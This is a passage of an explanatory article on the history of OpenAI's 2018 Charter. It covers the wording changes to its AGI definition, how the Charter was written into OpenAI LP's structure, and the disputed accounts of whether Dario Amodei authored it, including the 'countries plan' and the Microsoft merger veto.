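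The draft runs to about 360 words under the same four headings as the published version. Apart from the capital letters in the headings and some punctuation, these are all the differences:

| Draft, 2 April | Published, 9 April |
|---|---|
| "most economically-valuable creative work" | "most economically valuable work" |
| "always assiduously act" | "always diligently act" |
| "case by case agreements" | "case-by-case agreements" |
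| "the next 2 years" | "the next two years" |

Only the first of these differences affects the meaning. Under the draft, AGI had to outperform people at most work that was both valuable and creative, such as science, engineering, design or writing. The published definition covers all valuable work, including driving, bookkeeping, nursing and stacking shelves, and AGI has to outperform people at most of it.

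Dropping "creative" makes the test harder for some systems to meet and easier for others. A system that outdid people at research and writing but couldn't cook a meal or lift a patient might have met the draft definition but fail the published one. Machines that took over most routine jobs but had no new ideas could fail the draft definition but meet the published one, if routine jobs make up most of the economy. The deletion spares OpenAI an argument about which work counts as creative. It also moves the definition away from AI research, which is creative work and presumably what a laboratory worried about a race would want to watch most closely.

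The merge-and-assist clause also depends on the definition of AGI, because OpenAI owes a rival help only if the rival is close to building it. A laboratory with a brilliant automated scientist but no robots could have had a strong claim to that help if the definition had kept the word "creative", but with the word removed, OpenAI could more easily answer that the laboratory was still far from building AGI.

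Nobody in the released papers explains the change. Musk didn't ask for it in his reply, so either somebody else made it in the last week or Altman had sent him a slightly outdated copy. OpenAI's lawyers have since used the shorter wording, without "creative", to describe what Altman and Brockman understood by AGI when they were planning the laboratory in 2015.

By 2 April the Charter was almost finished. If people at OpenAI argued over the clause about rivals or the silence on nonprofit status, they did so earlier, and no document from those arguments is public. The court releases include no earlier draft. The published Charter is among the trial exhibits, but its introduction credits feedback from many people without naming any of them. Altman's email doesn't name a drafter either, and someone in charge would send a document round for comment whoever wrote it. Amodei's later claim to have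 begun the draft is consistent with these emails, but they don't confirm it.

### The Charter in OpenAI LP's paperwork

Altman sent Musk a term sheet for the new company on 31 August 2018, less than five months after the Charter came out. It opened by warning investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". According to the list of trial exhibits, it also stated that OpenAI's "duty to these principles and the advancement of our mission" came before any obligation to make a profit. The principles are presumably the Charter's. Altman wrote in the covering email that he didn't plan to take any equity, because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted".

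Jared Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it fitted the story of a noble cause for humanity. OpenAI registered the company in Delaware on 19 September and announced it the following March as OpenAI LP.

In the announcement, OpenAI said the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that this obligation "always comes first", even if it cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI also turned the Charter's loose promise about conflicts of interest into a rule. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

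This gave the Charter some of the legal force it lacked in April 2018, though mostly by protecting OpenAI from its investors. An investor who had signed would find it hard to complain if OpenAI gave up profits for the mission. An outsider who thought OpenAI was neglecting the mission got no new way to hold it to the mission, because the nonprofit's own board controlled the company. The limit on returns had also risen since Zilis's email of the previous spring, from 50 times the investment to 100 times for the first round.

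The draft that Altman sent Musk on 6 March 2019 already contained the announcement's sentence about being willing to "merge" with another organisation, so the stronger word was not a last-minute mistake. By then OpenAI had investors who could lose money if it gave way to a rival, and the sentence served as a warning to them.

Altman's draft was franker about why the company existed than the published post was. "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit," it read, adding that OpenAI had considered becoming a for-profit but feared this would mean giving up its mission. The version OpenAI published five days later omits both admissions and says instead that no existing legal structure "strikes the right balance".

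## What participants later said about who wrote it

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in late 2020 and now runs its rival Anthropic, says he started drafting the Charter in early 2018 and spent weeks discussing it with Altman and Brockman, arguing for what became the merge-and-assist clause. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in a New Yorker investigation into Altman's trustworthiness. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation on 6 April. The investigation's single paragraph on the drafting, in an article of about 18,000 words, is the fullest known account.

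### Amodei's notes

Amodei kept notes on Altman and Brockman for years, titled "My Experience with OpenAI" and marked "Private: Do Not Share". Colleagues shared the notes, and a collection of more than 200 pages, which also includes internal emails and memos, circulated in Silicon Valley before Farrow and Marantz quoted from it, usually a line or two at a time.

In the notes, Amodei complained about OpenAI: "Everything was a rotating set of schemes to raise money." He felt it needed "a clear statement of what it would do, what it would not do", and of how its existence would make the world better. He couldn't tell what, if anything, OpenAI's mission meant to the people in charge. He also noted that Altman's goal had been a laboratory focused on safety, "maybe not right away, but as soon as it can be". A charter would have been one way to hold Altman to that, though Farrow and Marantz don't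 quote Amodei making the connection.

Some of this is hindsight. Farrow and Marantz write that Amodei "later wrote" the line about schemes. They introduce the drafting with "Amodei has said" and don't quote the notes there, so a reader can't tell whether he recorded that account in 2018 or told someone years later.

Amodei did have some leverage in early 2018. Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, and Berber Jin described it in a Wall Street Journal feature that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in March 2026. After Musk left, Amodei and Altman agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever, because layoffs the year before had cut a staff of 60 by between 10% and 20%. Amodei said he would stay if those two weren't in charge, and Altman accepted. If Altman was trying to keep Amodei at about the time they were discussing the Charter, that would help explain how an employee got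 such a demanding promise into it. Hagey and Jin don't report that the Charter was part of the bargain.

### The "countries plan"

One of the schemes that most alarmed Amodei was known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan." It grew out of a presentation by Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer whom Amodei had hired in 2017 as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that they could help avert a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO.

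Hedley told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. According to several interviews and records from the time, Brockman then suggested that OpenAI could make money from the rivalry between governments, including those of China and Russia, possibly by getting them to bid against each other.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, said the goal was to set up "a prisoner's dilemma", in which each player does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Each government would pay for fear of being the one that hadn't, which Clark said "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Executives discussed the idea with at least one potential donor, but dropped it later that month after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley had the impression that Altman always gave more weight to losing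 staff than to the chance of causing a war between great powers.

Hagey and Jin date Hedley's presentation to the fall of 2017, and Farrow and Marantz say the plan collapsed before January 2018, so it at least roughly overlapped with the fight with Musk over control. The founders were already thinking about governments. In July 2017 Brockman had suggested to Musk that OpenAI might eventually become a government project. That summer Altman told US intelligence officials that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up with China, which he said had an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" under way. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

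To Vima gives a milder version, in which Brockman wanted to sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council "so as not to destabilize the world order". That is nearly the opposite of a bidding war, and it fits better with "Honest Thoughts", the September 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk about an AGI dictatorship. But Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was tantamount to treason, and he considered leaving.

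Brockman maintains that he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments. An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that people had "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, like an International Space Station for AI, and that calling it anything more was "utterly ridiculous". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, judged the plan "actually rather serious". His view is more convincing, because people don't usually threaten to resign over a passing remark, or take one to a donor. But the plan was short-lived, and the witnesses disagree about what it was.

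The story was also circulating before 2026. Al-Sibai reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had heard about it "from multiple people". This is hearsay, so it is weak evidence of what Brockman proposed or how seriously he meant it.

Altman pitched the next scheme, the coin offering, in January 2018 at an "A.G.I. weekend" he held at the Hotel Bel-Air in Los Angeles, where the guests included at least seven billionaires. The coin would be a global cryptocurrency "redeemable for the attention of the AGI". In his notes Amodei called the idea "absurd on its face" and asked whether Vladimir Putin would end up owning some of the tokens. He added that "in retrospect" he should have taken it more seriously as a warning about Altman, which is another sign that he wrote parts of the notes well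 after the events.

Neither article connects the countries plan to the Charter, but a connection seems likely, because Amodei says he wanted the Charter in response to schemes like these, and he began it within a few months of this one. Hedley's presentation may also have influenced the merge-and-assist clause. Hedley wanted laboratories to coordinate so that they wouldn't race, which requires the others to agree. OpenAI could make the promise in the clause by itself, at least until it had to work out terms with a rival.

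The Charter did not stop new fundraising schemes, if that was what Amodei hoped it would do. Altman was sounding out companies about capped returns in the same weeks, and nothing in the text prevented him. Amodei was not against corporate money as such, since a year later he helped pitch the Microsoft investment to Bill Gates.

### Who gets the credit

Farrow and Marantz quote only Amodei in their passage on the drafting. They print no reply from Altman or Brockman on who began the Charter, though they print denials and corrections from both men on many other points. Brockman, for instance, disputes a note in which Amodei quotes him as saying he wanted "money and power". The two men may have had no objection to Amodei's version, or the reporters may never have asked them about it.

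Brockman came closest to saying who wrote the Charter in a 2019 podcast interview, soon after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP. He said that getting people together to compile a single document "wasn't trivial", and described many conversations with employees during the Charter's design in which people objected that something was going in the wrong direction. This matches what OpenAI and Sutskever said in 2018 about contributions from many people. It is also compatible with Amodei's account, because one person could have started a draft that dozens of others then argued about.

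Brockman defended the merge-and-assist clause in the interview. He said that if another project was further ahead, OpenAI would help it succeed and would not try to "leapfrog" it. But he thought the commitment "can't just be unilateral", and that other serious developers should make similar ones. The Charter doesn't make OpenAI's commitment depend on others doing the same. Brockman may only have meant that he hoped others would follow.

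This may be the interview that annoyed Amodei. To Vima reports that he resented Brockman's going on a podcast to talk about the Charter, among other things, "despite having contributed less to it" than Amodei had. The comparison implies that Brockman did some of the work. It's unclear whether the comparison is Amodei's own or the reporters' finding.

Brockman had become closely identified with the text by then. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that he recited the Charter "like scripture" and that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it, according to a summary in The Next Web (2020). This doesn't make him the Charter's author, but it helps explain why a colleague who thought he himself had done more of the writing would mind.

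The trial of *Musk v. Altman* didn't settle who wrote the charter, and *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports nothing about its authorship. Wang reported that Brockman answered questions in May 2026 about "OpenAI's original charter". "I think it is still accurate," he testified, and he stood by it as a description of what OpenAI had been doing. "Original" could refer to the 2015 certificate of incorporation, but Wang describes the document's mission as serving humanity through artificial general intelligence, which sounds more like the 2018 text. Outside the testimony, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said that Brockman had mentioned the mission more than 50 times in two days and asked, "whose mission is it?", as part of an argument about whether OpenAI had betrayed it.

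### Amodei as a witness

Amodei has obvious reasons to want the credit. His company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI for customers and investors, and according to To Vima, people at Anthropic call their brand strategy the "healthy alternative". He has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. It suits that strategy well for him to have written OpenAI's best-known safety promise and then seen OpenAI break it.

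Amodei also cared about credit long before he had a company to promote. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and hadn't told him. In November 2019 Altman promised in an email to the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei may therefore have overestimated his own part in the Charter. But if he complained about the podcast while he was at OpenAI, as the complaint's place in Hagey and Jin's story suggests, he didn't invent his claim to the Charter to promote Anthropic.

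The people who back up his account of the period are not neutral either. Clark now works for him, and he hired Hedley. Farrow and Marantz were writing about whether Altman deserved trust, so they had reason to pick the notes that bore on that question. thezvi, no admirer of Altman, found their article mostly fair but put it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism.

The emails are consistent with his dates. Brockman's "moral high ground" message of 31 January 2018 doesn't promise to help a rival, but by 2 April the clause was in a nearly finished draft. A start in early 2018 followed by weeks of argument would fit between those dates, but so would the same work by anyone else who began writing that winter.

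In his message, Brockman had already told Musk that he would rather lose to Google than race it to disaster, so the idea was not wholly new to him when Amodei pressed it, though he may have first got it from Amodei. On the present evidence, OpenAI's leaders shared a fear of a race, and Amodei has the best claim to having originated the promise about the rival.

He says only that he started a draft and argued for a clause. In the remarks Farrow and Marantz quote, he does not claim to have written the final text, and he does not say who resisted the clause or why the Charter does not mention OpenAI's nonprofit status.

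### Microsoft and the power to block mergers

Amodei was still attached to the merge-and-assist clause in spring 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Many people on the safety team, which he led, feared that the contract would override OpenAI's ethical commitments. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it.

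In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm it. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he doesn't remember this. thezvi corrected this to say Altman *claims* not to remember, which is fair, since neither version amounts to a denial.

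This episode gives some support to Amodei's story about 2018, because people tend to fight for the clauses they put in. But Amodei is again the main source, and he could have fought just as hard for a clause that someone else had written. The ranked list would be better evidence than his memory of it, but Farrow and Marantz don't say whether they saw the list.

OpenAI publicly presented the deal as consistent with its principles. Microsoft was to be its preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI, and Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any of it. If a licence went against the mission, he said, "we won't do it." He was describing a limit on licensing, which is different from a veto over mergers.

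How much damage the veto did depends on what the clause means. Farrow and Marantz illustrate it with OpenAI winding itself down and donating its resources to Google, and a veto over mergers could well have prevented something like that. But the Charter never mentions a merger, so Amodei's "eighty per cent" makes sense only if he thought the clause covered one. If he did write the clause, he left out a provision he thought it contained.
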